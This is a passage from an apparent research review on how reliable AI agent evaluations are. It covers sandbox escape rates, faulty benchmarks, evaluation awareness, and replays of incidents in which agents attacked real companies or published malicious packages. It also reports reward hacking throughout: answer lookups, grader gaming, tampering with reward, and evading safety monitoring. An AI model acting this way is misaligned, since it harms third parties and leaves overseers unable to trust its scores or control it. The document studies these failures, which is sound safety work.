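Assuming that runs are independent causes an even larger error, because runs of the same exercise share the same faults. Suppose a developer divides 300,000 runs equally among 100 environments, and whether a run can fail depends entirely on its environment's configuration. All 3,000 runs in an environment would then have the same result, so the developer would have only 100 independent results. If all 100 were clean, the developer could claim only that fewer than about 3% of such environments are faulty.

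Real faults usually fall between these extremes. A standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of runs in each environment and ρ is the correlation between them. With 3,000 runs per environment, a correlation of 0.01 makes 300,000 runs equivalent to about 9,700 independent ones. This raises the upper bound on the failure rate from one in 100,000 to roughly one in 3,200.

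An upper bound on the escape rate applies only to the kind of agent tested, and newer agents may exceed it. SandboxEscapeBench has five scenarios at its two hardest levels. If a model attempts each one five times and all 25 attempts fail, the tester can put its escape rate on those scenarios below about 11%. That bound could have been correct for the leading models in March and still not have helped an operator predict the performance of Mythos Preview, which solved all five.

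Longer runs can also make a sandbox more likely to fail. The researchers saw models crash their sandboxes only in the later round, which had stronger models and much larger budgets. They think each step carries a small risk of a crash, which becomes noticeable over a very long run. A failure rate measured in short runs will therefore tend to be too low for long ones, so a developer that gives its agents more time needs to test the sandbox again, even if nothing else has changed.

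## Whether evaluation scores can be trusted under pressure

An evaluation score can be wrong even when the agent stays inside its sandbox. Broken tasks and poor tools usually make a model look less capable than it is, while cheating or finding the answers online makes it look more capable. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, or worse if it thinks nothing around it is real.

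### Faulty tasks

In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to check 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a common scoring method). The agent looked for instructions that left out something the scorer required, environments that lacked a necessary tool or file, and scorers that rejected right answers or accepted wrong ones. It found a major fault in 25.7% of tasks. The rate was 13.2% for mathematics, where most answers are numbers, and 42.2% for safety and alignment, the highest of any field. Safety tests often rely on an AI judge or a complicated marking scheme, and about half of the safety and alignment faults were in the scoring.

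The true share could be higher or lower than a quarter. Human experts fully confirmed 73% of a sample of the major faults the agent reported and at least partly confirmed 91%, so some were false alarms. But the agent also missed real faults, finding only 14 of the 21 problems that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, had independently fixed.

When the researchers removed the faulty tasks from Terminal-Bench 2 and from SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, average scores rose by nearly 10% and some models changed rank. Removing tasks that were hard but not faulty would also raise scores, so the researchers checked whether their agent was just flagging tasks that models had failed, and concluded that it was not.

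Careful human review does not catch every fault in a benchmark. SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix real problems in open-source software. Before releasing it in 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each task and kept 500 that seemed sound. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers re-examined 138 tasks that one of its models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. One task's tests rejected many correct solutions because they required a function name that the instructions never mentioned.

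That comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full test, so a model that knew only what was in the instructions would struggle to score much above 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room for a model with better programming skills to score higher.

Newer tests have similar problems. *Veritas* (2026) describes an audit that ran correct answers and deliberately wrong ones through official scorers. In Agents' Last Exam, the scorers for 27 of 82 tasks accepted a wrong answer or rejected a correct one. The AI judge in another benchmark, MCP-Atlas, changed its verdict on 72 of 500 tasks when given the identical answer again.

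Impossible tasks are harder to find when nobody has a solution to check against. In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that some of their 898 hacking tasks may be impossible and that they don't have a working solution for every one. Their best agent solved 157, and agents solved 239 across all their experiments. OpenAI later counted 700 tasks that models had solved, but it accepted any correct flag, however the agent got it. If the designers had discarded every task still unsolved in May, they would probably have lost hundreds that stronger models could do. But keeping the impossible ones lowers scores and, as OpenAI found in July, gives agents a reason to look for another way to succeed.

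### Poor tools and inconsistent results

In January 2026, an international network of AI safety institutes and similar government bodies published *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to test agents. The study focused more on what affects the results than on how well the models did. In the hacking part, three of the institutes gave two open models ten attempts at each task in two task sets, Cybench and Intercode.

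A search of the Intercode transcripts found signs of environment faults, such as missing files or unresponsive services, in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. One prompt told agents to use a file called "encrypt.txt" when the file was called "encrypt.py", and this mistake alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. The search looked only for certain phrases, so it could not show that a fault caused each failure. A more capable model might also have worked around many of the faults. A broken environment can therefore distort comparisons between models as well as lower scores, because it does not lower every model's score equally.

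Luck also affected the scores. Of the 79 Intercode tasks, one model solved 45 on some attempts but not on others, and the other model was inconsistent on 39. With a single attempt per task, chance would have decided the result on about half the tasks. Five attempts made the results more certain, but ten added little. ExploitGym's main results come from one attempt per task, partly because each attempt is expensive.

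Doubling the amount of text the models could produce barely improved their scores, but that may not hold for stronger models. When ExploitGym extended the time limit from two hours to six, Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first half hour, while Claude Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after two hours. Evaluations that keep a limit set for older models can therefore underestimate newer ones.

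The other part of the joint exercise tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak private information. Two AI judges marked the transcripts, and people then marked them independently. One judge disagreed with the people in 15–36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23–41%. The judges were usually more lenient, which would make agents look safer than they were. They sometimes passed an agent that had started a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, while people failed it for starting the task.

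The scoring also mixed safety with competence. On some harmless tasks, an agent that could not use its tools received the same "fail" as one that leaked a password. On harmful tasks, technical failures made it hard to tell what a more competent agent would have done.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a study of such behaviour in its hacking tests. AISI calls it cheating when a model goes outside a task's scope or breaks an explicit rule, whether or not it means to deceive anyone. An AI monitor flagged possible cases in the transcripts. AISI adjusted the monitor to reduce false alarms and checked it against examples that people had found.

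Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five models in 475 runs each, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). All five tried to cheat in some runs. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of its runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that were not their targets, and probed the test software for answers. Cheating did not consistently rise or fall with capability, which AISI takes as a sign that how developers train a model also matters.

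These figures count attempts to cheat, so they do not show how much cheating raised the scores. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing a capability result, and as far as it knows, none of its published scores include a pass obtained by cheating. However, its reviewers could have missed some cases.

Asking the models about their cheating was not a reliable check. They described it as wrong less than half the time, and often did not mention it in their chain of thought. In one test, a configuration mistake made the task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's test infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage. AISI published this four days before it began the July test in which agents with open internet access targeted real people.

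How much cheating changes a score depends partly on how the evaluator counts it. METR (2026) ran into this when it tried to measure the "time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic harness. The estimate varied enormously with the treatment of those runs:

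| Treatment of cheated runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting every cheated run as a failure may be too harsh, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly, but counting them as successes is too generous. Excluding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR did not consider any of the three resulting figures robust. It still judged that the model was not far ahead of others in programming and research, based on the long-term trend and other test scores supplied by OpenAI.

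An unintended route can sometimes show real skill. In ExploitGym, many agents captured the flag through a different flaw from the one they were told to exploit. Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, 157 of them through the intended flaw. GPT-5.5 captured 210, 120 of them through the intended flaw. The two models look almost equal on total flags, but Mythos Preview has a clear lead when only intended solutions are counted. The total is arguably the better guide to how much damage an attacker could do, while the stricter count is better for judging how dangerous a particular flaw is.

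AI judges had to read the transcripts to tell the two kinds of success apart. On 58 attempts that experts had labelled, a judge based on GPT-5.5 matched the experts every time, and one based on Claude Opus 4.6 made two mistakes, both too lenient. Only the Claude judge marked the Mythos Preview runs, so that model's count of 157 may be slightly too high, though it was still checked much better than it would have been with the flag alone.

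Cheating may also become more common when a model thinks for longer. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a weak positive link between reasoning effort and the rate of cheating, though the strength of the link varied a lot between models. Evaluators who let a model think longer in order to measure what it can do may therefore also see more cheating.

### Answers available online

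An agent with internet access can look up answers during a test. In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman searched old transcripts at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models. They found agents reading published walkthroughs of hacking exercises and downloading newer versions of software that already contained the fix. Hamin and Edelman call this "solution contamination" and distinguish it from "grader gaming", in which an agent exploits a weakness in the scoring.

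Successful cheating of either kind was rare in these transcripts. Agents succeeded by finding the answer online in at least 0.3% of Cybench runs and at least 0.1% of SWE-bench Verified runs. The highest rate was 4.8%, in an internal hacking test where agents gamed the grader by crashing a server instead of exploiting the intended flaw. The true rates may be higher because the search could have missed cases. Even a low rate can matter on a hard test. If a model succeeded in only 10% of runs, successful cheating in 4.8% of runs would account for almost half its score.

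Disconnecting the agent from the internet stops it from looking up answers, but not from recalling answers it saw in training. The software used in SWE-bench Verified and the official solutions are both public. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to test what they had memorized. All three could reproduce the official solution or the exact wording of the problem for at least some tasks.

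OpenAI first became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the instructions did not clearly ask for. The model's chain of thought showed that it remembered the setting from the software's later release notes. Faulty tasks can help reveal leaked answers, because a model that passes a test it could not fairly pass must have got information from elsewhere.

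OpenAI stopped reporting scores on this benchmark and recommended a newer one, in which it found fewer and milder leaks. It also favours tests that experts write privately, though these cost more and are harder for outsiders to check for faults. ExploitGym involves a similar compromise. It has no full set of published solutions, which protects it from leaks but makes its impossible tasks harder to identify.

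Blocking the internet also changes what a test measures, which is why UK AISI allowed access in its July test. Looking up a published method is legitimate if the test measures what an attacker could do, but it is cheating if the test measures whether the model can work out the method itself. Evaluators need to decide which of these they are measuring before they run the test, and give every model the same access.

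### An invented example

Suppose two models take a test of 100 tasks. Model A passes 50 and Model B passes 44. Reviewers then discover that 20 of the tasks are impossible to solve as intended. Model A passed five of these by cheating, and it also cheated on nine of the other 80. Model B did not cheat and passed none of the impossible tasks.

| Stage of the review | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
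| Original score | 50 of 100 (50%) | 44 of 100 (44%) |
| After removing the impossible tasks | 45 of 80 (56%) | 44 of 80 (55%) |
| After also counting cheated passes as failures | 36 of 80 (45%) | 44 of 80 (55%) |

Removing the impossible tasks raises both scores and would, on its own, leave Model A narrowly ahead. Rejecting the cheated passes as well lowers Model A's score and puts Model B ten percentage points ahead. But the final row may understate Model A's score, because it might have solved some of those nine tasks without the shortcuts. Its fair score could be anywhere from 45% to 56%, a range that includes Model B's 55%. The reviewers could narrow the range by closing the shortcuts and running the nine tasks again.

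### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's belief, right or wrong, that it is being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use in *EvalDetectBench*. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model read each transcript and answered up to five questions about it, such as whether the conversation seemed to serve a practical purpose or to measure performance. The transcript's score was the share of the model's answers that pointed to a test.

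The researchers then calculated how often a randomly chosen test transcript would score higher than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect recognition would give 1. The models' results ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than the company's older ones. Models released since then are probably better.

The differences between models are less certain than the overall result. Every model judged transcripts written by Claude models to be more like real use, and questions that worked well for one model worked poorly for another. Li and colleagues corrected for both effects, which can otherwise be larger than the differences between models, but they had to assume that the models answered honestly.

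A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, or act on it. The evidence on behaviour is mixed. In an experiment described in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Anthropic suppressed patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were linked to fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned less often that it was being tested, and misbehaved more, which suggests that its good behaviour partly depended on recognising the test. A study by Goodfire and UK AISI, which Bharadwaj summarises, found that newer open models more often mention being tested and that this makes them look safer than they are.

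However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. The findings may conflict partly because recognising a test is different from mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that internal activity differed between test prompts and real ones in all six models it examined. According to research reviewed in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), what a model learned about evaluations in training may make it behave more safely even if it never mentions a test. Recognising a test could therefore affect a model's behaviour even if mentioning it has little effect.

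The effect also varies in size and direction between models, so there is no standard correction for safety scores. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which reports experiments on 37 open models, argues that anyone making a safety claim from a benchmark should specify which kind of awareness they measured.

Evaluators often deal with models recognising tests by looking for transcripts in which the model does not mention being tested. Anthropic chose its main case studies this way in one set of audits, but acknowledged that this was "far from enough", since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. An outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of another model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the tests.

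Awareness of being in a simulation can also make a model look worse. In the joint exercise, one agent invented a false identity and used it to apply for a US social security number, then advised using "such simulations responsibly and ethically". In at least seven cases in English, an agent seemed to know that its surroundings were simulated. Such an agent might refuse the same request from a real customer, or it might mistake the customer for a simulation, as Claude Mythos 5 did with the real internet, and do the same harm.

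Evaluation awareness is less of a problem for capability tests. A model that completes a task without cheating can do the task, whether or not it knew it was being tested. A failure is harder to interpret, because a model that recognises a test might deliberately underperform.

### Open-world evaluations

One response to these problems is to run fewer tests and study each one much more closely. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) propose supplementing benchmarks by giving agents long, realistic tasks, often on live services. People may help the agents past obstacles unrelated to the skill being tested, and experts read the transcripts instead of relying on a single score.

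In the first test, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The researchers were measuring the agent's ability and expected that hiding the test from capable models would become impractical, so they told the agent it was being evaluated. It built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved the app ten days later.

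People had to step in five times, but only once because of the agent's mistake, when it forgot where to find its login details. The other interruptions came from Apple's rules and a software crash, and an automatic test might have counted any of these as the agent's failure. The transcripts also show that the agent made up a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for one, which a pass mark would have hidden. Apple approved the app anyway, although the app's sound switch did nothing.

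The test cost about $1,000, of which only $25 went on building and submitting the app. The agent spent nearly all the rest checking whether Apple had replied, so a better setup could make the test much cheaper. Staff also spent about eight hours preparing the test, and someone with the right expertise had to read the results. Larger projects cost far more. Anthropic spent about $20,000 on having agents build a compiler, a program that translates code into a form computers can run.

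The main objection to such a test is that other researchers cannot easily repeat it. Apple may change its rules, its reviewers may decide differently, and later agents may find accounts of the experiment online. A single success shows that an agent can do the task, but not how often it would succeed or whether another agent is better. Kapoor and colleagues accept these limits and recommend publishing the transcripts, so that others can at least check the analysis, and recording every human intervention and the full cost.

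Their method deals fairly well with faulty tasks and simple kinds of cheating, because people can fix irrelevant obstacles and review how the agent succeeded. It does less about evaluation awareness, and giving the agent internet access makes answers easier to find. It also reduces containment somewhat. The app test ran in a virtual machine, with daily checks by the researchers and human approval before release, but the agent still sent false information to a real company, and the researchers didn't notice until they reviewed the transcripts. They recommend monitoring such tests as they happen. After the incidents of July, that looks like a minimum requirement for any test on live services.

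## Experiments on how agents behave under pressure

Even a closely studied test, such as the App Store project, shows only what an agent did once. To predict what agents will do, researchers also need to know how often the agent would do it again and what would have stopped it. After the incidents of summer 2026, Anthropic investigated this by rerunning models from points in the original transcripts and by recreating the situations in simulation. Other researchers had been putting models under similar pressure since 2025, using impossible tasks, deadlines, and rules that block the only way to reach a goal.

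### Replaying the incidents

Resampling means restarting a model from a chosen point in a transcript, often with altered evidence, to see how its behaviour changes. Everything before the edit stays the same, so researchers can attribute a change in behaviour to the edit. In Anthropic's experiments, an AI grader judged whether the model still took the harmful action. To follow a model for several steps, the researchers had another Claude model make up the tool outputs.

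Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. Anthropic replayed parts of that transcript unchanged and with three different edits:

| Edit to the transcript | Only read pages or data | Tried to change data, bypass a login or scan | Total acting against the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 21% | 69% |
| Registration record showing a long-established business | 50% | 17% | 67% |
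| Notice on the company's system forbidding access | 21% | 2% | 23% |
| Explicit note from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are consistent with 48 samples per condition, which would make the difference between 69% and 67% a single sample. More proof that the company was real made no difference, because the model already believed it, but a refusal of permission did. Without prompting, Opus 4.7 questioned who owned the system or whether it had permission in only 1.5% of reruns. When the researchers asked whether it had authorisation, it said yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had granted that authorisation, it conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. A clear statement of scope in the original prompt might therefore have prevented the attack.

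Claude Mythos 5 was much harder to stop. The researchers restarted it just before it committed to publishing a malicious software package, and added signs that the network was real. The share of samples in which it acknowledged that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead about 45% of the time, much as before. In one sample it reasoned that it had found either the real package index or a very complete simulation, and was "proceeding regardless". It abandoned its original route only after the researchers added a line stating that the host was on the public internet and was not a replica. Even then, in 22% of samples it looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

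The two models therefore need different remedies. Opus 4.7 seems not to have considered a question that it could answer correctly when asked. Mythos 5 could recognize the evidence and continue anyway. Real systems rarely include a notice that they are not part of an exercise, so an agent that needs one will often have to act without it.

The internal research model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns, and it never did so when the researchers replaced the real company's name with an invented one. The researchers also wrote the start of the model's reasoning for it. The model always stopped when this text said the situation was real, never stopped when it said the internet was simulated, and stopped 14% of the time when it was neutral.

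A 5.5% chance of stopping could still end most attacks eventually. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every further ten actions, half of all runs would stop within about 120 actions. But if the model's decisions depend heavily on its earlier ones, a run that continues once may continue indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

### Momentum and a way to quit

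Anthropic suspected that Mythos 5 kept going partly because it had already started. To test this, the researchers inserted a message reminding the model that only the systems named in its task were in scope. When the reminder was the last thing the model read before acting, it stopped 90% of the time. The rate fell to 55% when one turn of the model's own activity came between the reminder and the action, and to 40% with three turns. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic found the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth.

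A rule whose effect halves within a few turns would be of little use in a run of nearly 2,000 actions. However, the researchers inserted these reminders when the model was already close to doing harm. A rule given at the start of a run might work better, because the agent would read it before it had committed to a plan.

When questioned soon after deciding to publish the package, Mythos 5 acknowledged in up to about 88% of answers that its actions might affect real systems. The figure fell to about 15% by its 250th action and was near zero when it published the package. The harness twice replaced the model's earlier context with a summary to save space. After the second summary, the figure rose back to about 40%, which suggests that the accumulated record of the model's own reasoning had been sustaining its belief that its actions wouldn't affect real systems. This evidence is weak, because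 the first summary had no such effect.

An explicit way to quit worked much better for the internal research model. Anthropic changed the model's instructions to offer a command for ending the task if the environment had failed, and promised no penalty for using it with a valid reason. When the researchers restarted the model at the moment it found its target offline, it gave up within four turns every time. When they restarted it later, while it was reasoning about whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time. An exit seems most useful as soon as something goes wrong, before the agent starts looking for another way to finish.

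Anthropic also put newer models into the old transcripts to see whether they would take the next harmful step. In the Mythos 5 transcript, Mythos 5 declined to proceed about 23% of the time, compared with about 85% for Mythos 5.1 and 100% for Opus 5. But Opus 5 almost never declined in the internal research model's transcript, so a developer that had tested it only on the Mythos 5 transcript would have thought the problem was solved. Mythos 5.1 declined about 75% of the time in the internal research model's transcript.

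### Simulated incidents

Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents to see how models behave from the start of a task. An AI auditor sets up the situation, simulates what the model finds there, and adapts as the run continues, trying to draw out bad behaviour. Nothing in the simulation reaches a real system.

The capture-the-flag scenario gives the model a hacking exercise whose only solution lies on a simulated internet, outside the stated scope. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted something malicious such as a compromised package, deceived a person, or broke into a third party's system. Another scenario gives the model ordinary tasks in software engineering, data engineering and system operations that it cannot finish without probing or crossing the boundary of a simulated sandbox.

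| Model | Severely harmful action in the capture-the-flag scenario | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 was by far the worst model in the capture-the-flag scenario, which Anthropic ran 150 times. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better, but no better than the older Opus 4.6 and 4.7. If each model had 150 runs, the gap between 22% for Opus 4.7 and 31% for Opus 5 could be due to chance. The results show that the newest models lack whatever made Mythos 5 so extreme, but they don't show that Claude models have steadily improved at this kind of task.

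The sandbox results show a clearer improvement, with the rate of attempts to leave falling from 70% for Sonnet 4.6 to 0% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's text describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try to leave, but its chart shows a higher rate for Sonnet 4.6. These tasks did not involve hacking, so models are sometimes willing to push past a boundary even when they haven't been asked to attack anything. That weakens Anthropic's reassurance that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, although, unlike most ordinary tasks, these had no permitted solution.

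Anthropic got a very different result from a simplified version of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. The model again faced a task it could not complete honestly, and it could find a message board where other agents had left notes on how to attack a simulated Hugging Face. Anthropic made each technical step easy so that the test would measure willingness more than skill. None of the eight production models in the table attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but a variant of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to reward hack did so in 38% of runs.

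The 38% attack rate has an uncertainty range of about 26% to 52%, which matches 19 attacks in 50 runs. If each production model also had 50 runs, zero attacks would still be consistent with a true attack rate of up to about 6% for any one of them. The simulation also left out much of the social pressure of the real incident, because notes from absent agents are a weaker influence than hundreds of peers who answer questions, assign work and urge one another on.

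### Training a model to cheat

The reward-hacking variant tested Anthropic's suspicion that flawed training had contributed to the summer's incidents. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and a scorer rewards the attempts that succeed. If the scorer also rewards cheating, the model learns to cheat. It might also learn a broader lesson, such as that the score matters more than the rules.

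Anthropic deliberately trained an Opus-class model on 80 of its own reinforcement learning environments that it knew were flawed. Monitoring had caught models cheating in some of them during real training runs, and reviewers had found that others were open to cheating. The company normally tries to repair or remove such environments. It then tested the resulting model in simulations where another AI model supplied every tool output.

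The variant broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated systems belonging to its developer and to outsiders. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so it could cheat. In one test, it gave advice on building biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The same model before the extra training and several public Claude models did not misbehave as much in the hacking simulations.

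This is good evidence that learning to cheat can lead to much worse behaviour, because it compares the same model before and after. But a before-and-after comparison alone cannot separate the effect of cheating from the effect of extra training. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) controls for this in a smaller experiment, which trained some models on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and known loopholes, and others on a version with the loopholes closed. The paper also reports that giving models about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour did not protect them from becoming more broadly misaligned once they had learned to cheat.

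Outsiders cannot exactly repeat Anthropic's earlier study of emergent misalignment from reward hacking, because they have neither Claude's weights nor the details of Anthropic's training environments. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* tried to reproduce the study without them, so its researchers could not tell in advance whether the result would hold for other models. The 80-environment experiment will have the same weakness until other developers try it on their own flawed environments.

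The amount of exposure to flawed environments also matters. During a month-long review in spring 2026, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production training for faults that included openness to cheating, broken tasks and misconfiguration. Ordinary models had therefore trained on some flawed environments, but mixed with many sound ones. The variant shows what concentrated exposure can do, but not that a smaller amount caused the incidents. Anthropic has not found a single cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. Mild forms of such reasoning appeared in roughly 2–4% of the training episodes that Anthropic checked across five models, but did not become more common as training continued.

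What OpenAI calls reward-seeking may link cheating in training to attacks in a test. A reward-seeking model adjusts its behaviour to what it believes its grader rewards. OpenAI reports that versions of several leading models, saved partway through training, reason explicitly about what the grader will reward. This is consistent with the Hugging Face incident, in which agents searched for information about a check that OpenAI's grader did not perform. A reward-seeking model could be dangerous even if the grader is sound, because the model may be wrong about what the grader rewards and acts on that belief.

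Training can also reduce biased reasoning. Anthropic has environments in which an obstacle makes the task impossible, and the model earns reward only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle. Researchers took a version of Mythos 5 saved midway through training and continued training it on a wider set of these and similar environments. They scored the severity of the model's biased reasoning from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. The median score fell from 6 to 2, compared with 4 for the released Mythos 5.

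Anthropic had tried early versions of a few such environments before the release, but dropped them partly because weak evidence suggested they made the model lazier. It now considers this a mistake. Developers and their customers also want agents that do not give up too soon, and the decision illustrates how this goal can conflict with safety in ways that simple safety scores can hide.

### Instructions and harnesses

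Changing a model's instructions is much easier than retraining it. In preliminary experiments on ExploitGym, OpenAI cut attacks on out-of-scope infrastructure to less than 1% of the baseline by replacing its sparse research prompts with a product's harness and system prompt. The technical report attributes this result to Codex in one place and to ChatGPT in another.

OpenAI does not publish the baseline rate or explain which part of the change reduced it. A product's harness may give the agent different tools as well as better instructions. The remaining risk depends on the baseline and the number of agents. If half of 10,000 agents would attack out-of-scope systems under the research prompts, 50 would still do so at 1% of that rate, and one could be enough if it shared what it found. Even so, few other precautions offer a hundredfold reduction for so little effort.

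Independent research had already found that prompt wording can matter this much. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the automatic tests in two sets of programming problems so that they contradicted the written instructions. A model that followed the instructions would fail the tests, so every pass was cheating. On one set of coding puzzles, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under the loosest wording, but only 1% of the time when the prompt told it to stop and explain if it found a faulty test. The cheating rate of OpenAI's o3 fell from above 85% to 33%.

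Stricter wording helped far less on larger and more realistic software problems, reducing GPT-5's cheating only from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. These models are now well out of date, but the contrast is a reason to test a prompt on tasks like those it will be used for. OpenAI's result is encouraging partly because it comes from ExploitGym, where the original failure happened.

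Some models cheated less on the harder problems when they had a way to quit. When Zhong and colleagues let agents flag a task for human attention and leave, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Opus 4.1's rate changed much less, but Anthropic's internal research model used its exit readily. An option to quit seems worth offering, but developers cannot assume that every model will take it.

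Zhong and colleagues also compared the prompts with technical restrictions on access to the tests. Hiding the tests from the agents reduced successful cheating almost to zero, but the agents then solved fewer of the normal problems. Making the tests read-only preserved legitimate performance and stopped agents from editing them, which was the most common kind of cheating among Claude models, but it did not stop all other kinds. Unlike an instruction, such a restriction does not depend on the agent's cooperation.

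### Deadlines and rising targets

Real work also involves bosses, budgets and deadlines. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) tested 12 models in 979 scenarios about hacking, biological and chemical risks, and AI systems that copy themselves or gather resources. Each scenario gave the agent a safe tool and a harmful one that would achieve the same result. The instructions named the harmful tool, forbade its use and described the damage it would cause. The safe tool then failed every time, with an error message citing a fault elsewhere in the system.

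If the agent did not use the harmful tool, it received up to 12 messages of increasing pressure. In the time-pressure version, the deadline moved from more than six months away to less than an hour, and the senders became more senior. Other versions applied pressure through money, scarce resources, threats to replace the agent, offers of more power, or hints that nobody was watching. On average, models used the harmful tool in 18.6% of scenarios before any pressure message and in 46.9% by the end. The final rates ranged from 10.5% for o3 to 79% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

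The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the messages, because an agent under pressure also had many more turns in which to give in and had seen the safe tool fail more often. Sehwag and colleagues found that some models often used the harmful tool immediately after a new message, which suggests that the messages had some effect. The design does not show how much of the rise came from the messages rather than from time and repeated failure.

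When Sehwag and colleagues asked the models whether they were allowed to use the harmful tools, more than 99% of the answers were "no", so ignorance of the rules does not explain the misuse. Yet giving a harmful tool a harmless-sounding name, while keeping its description and warning the same, raised the average rate of misuse from 46.9% to 64.2%, and the rate for OpenAI's o4-mini from 15.8% to 59.3%. Some models seem to have relied heavily on alarming words in the tools' names to avoid misuse, and an agent on a real network may not encounter such words.

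Long tasks and unreliable tools can put agents under pressure, even without threatening messages. In a preliminary study reported in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) extended a travel-planning test to more than fifty steps in one version and made the tools unreliable in another. Agents broke more of the rules in both versions and were especially likely to miss explicit requirements such as a budget. They may have chosen to break the rules to finish the task, or they may have lost track of the rules in a long and confusing run.

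Jiang and Tang favour the first explanation, and report that models with stronger reasoning abilities declined faster because they constructed justifications for breaking rules. *Agentic Pressure* (2026) models the idea mathematically and finds that, as pressure builds, breaking a rule becomes the agent's best way to preserve its usefulness. This is plausible for an agent that gives most weight to the task, but the mathematics cannot establish how much weight a particular model gives to the rules, so that requires experiments.

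Good behaviour early in a run may not last. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) reports tests in which agents managed simulated economic decisions over 30 periods while their performance targets rose. Some agents began to break rules they had previously followed, while others continued to comply. Agents could also respond differently to the same rule depending on whether the pressure came from the user, another participant or their own objective. An agent could therefore pass a short test with one source of pressure and still fail later.

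### When only a forbidden route works

*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, September 2026) comes closer than the other benchmarks to the incidents at Irregular. It has 30 web-security tasks in which the agent can reach the flag only by breaking the stated scope. In one, the agent must check whether an ordinary helpdesk account can read a restricted ticket, but it can do so only by changing the ticket's owner, which the prompt forbids. Each agent also attempts the same task without the restriction, to show whether it has the skill to succeed.

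An agent that submits the flag under the restriction must have broken the rules, whatever its motives, and submitted flags proved violations in 227 of 1,440 restricted runs. An AI judge read the remaining transcripts and found violations in 331 more runs. In 46 of those, the agent obtained the flag through a forbidden action but did not submit it. A scorer that checked only the final answer would have counted all 331 as failures to solve the task, and a reader might have mistaken them for obedience.

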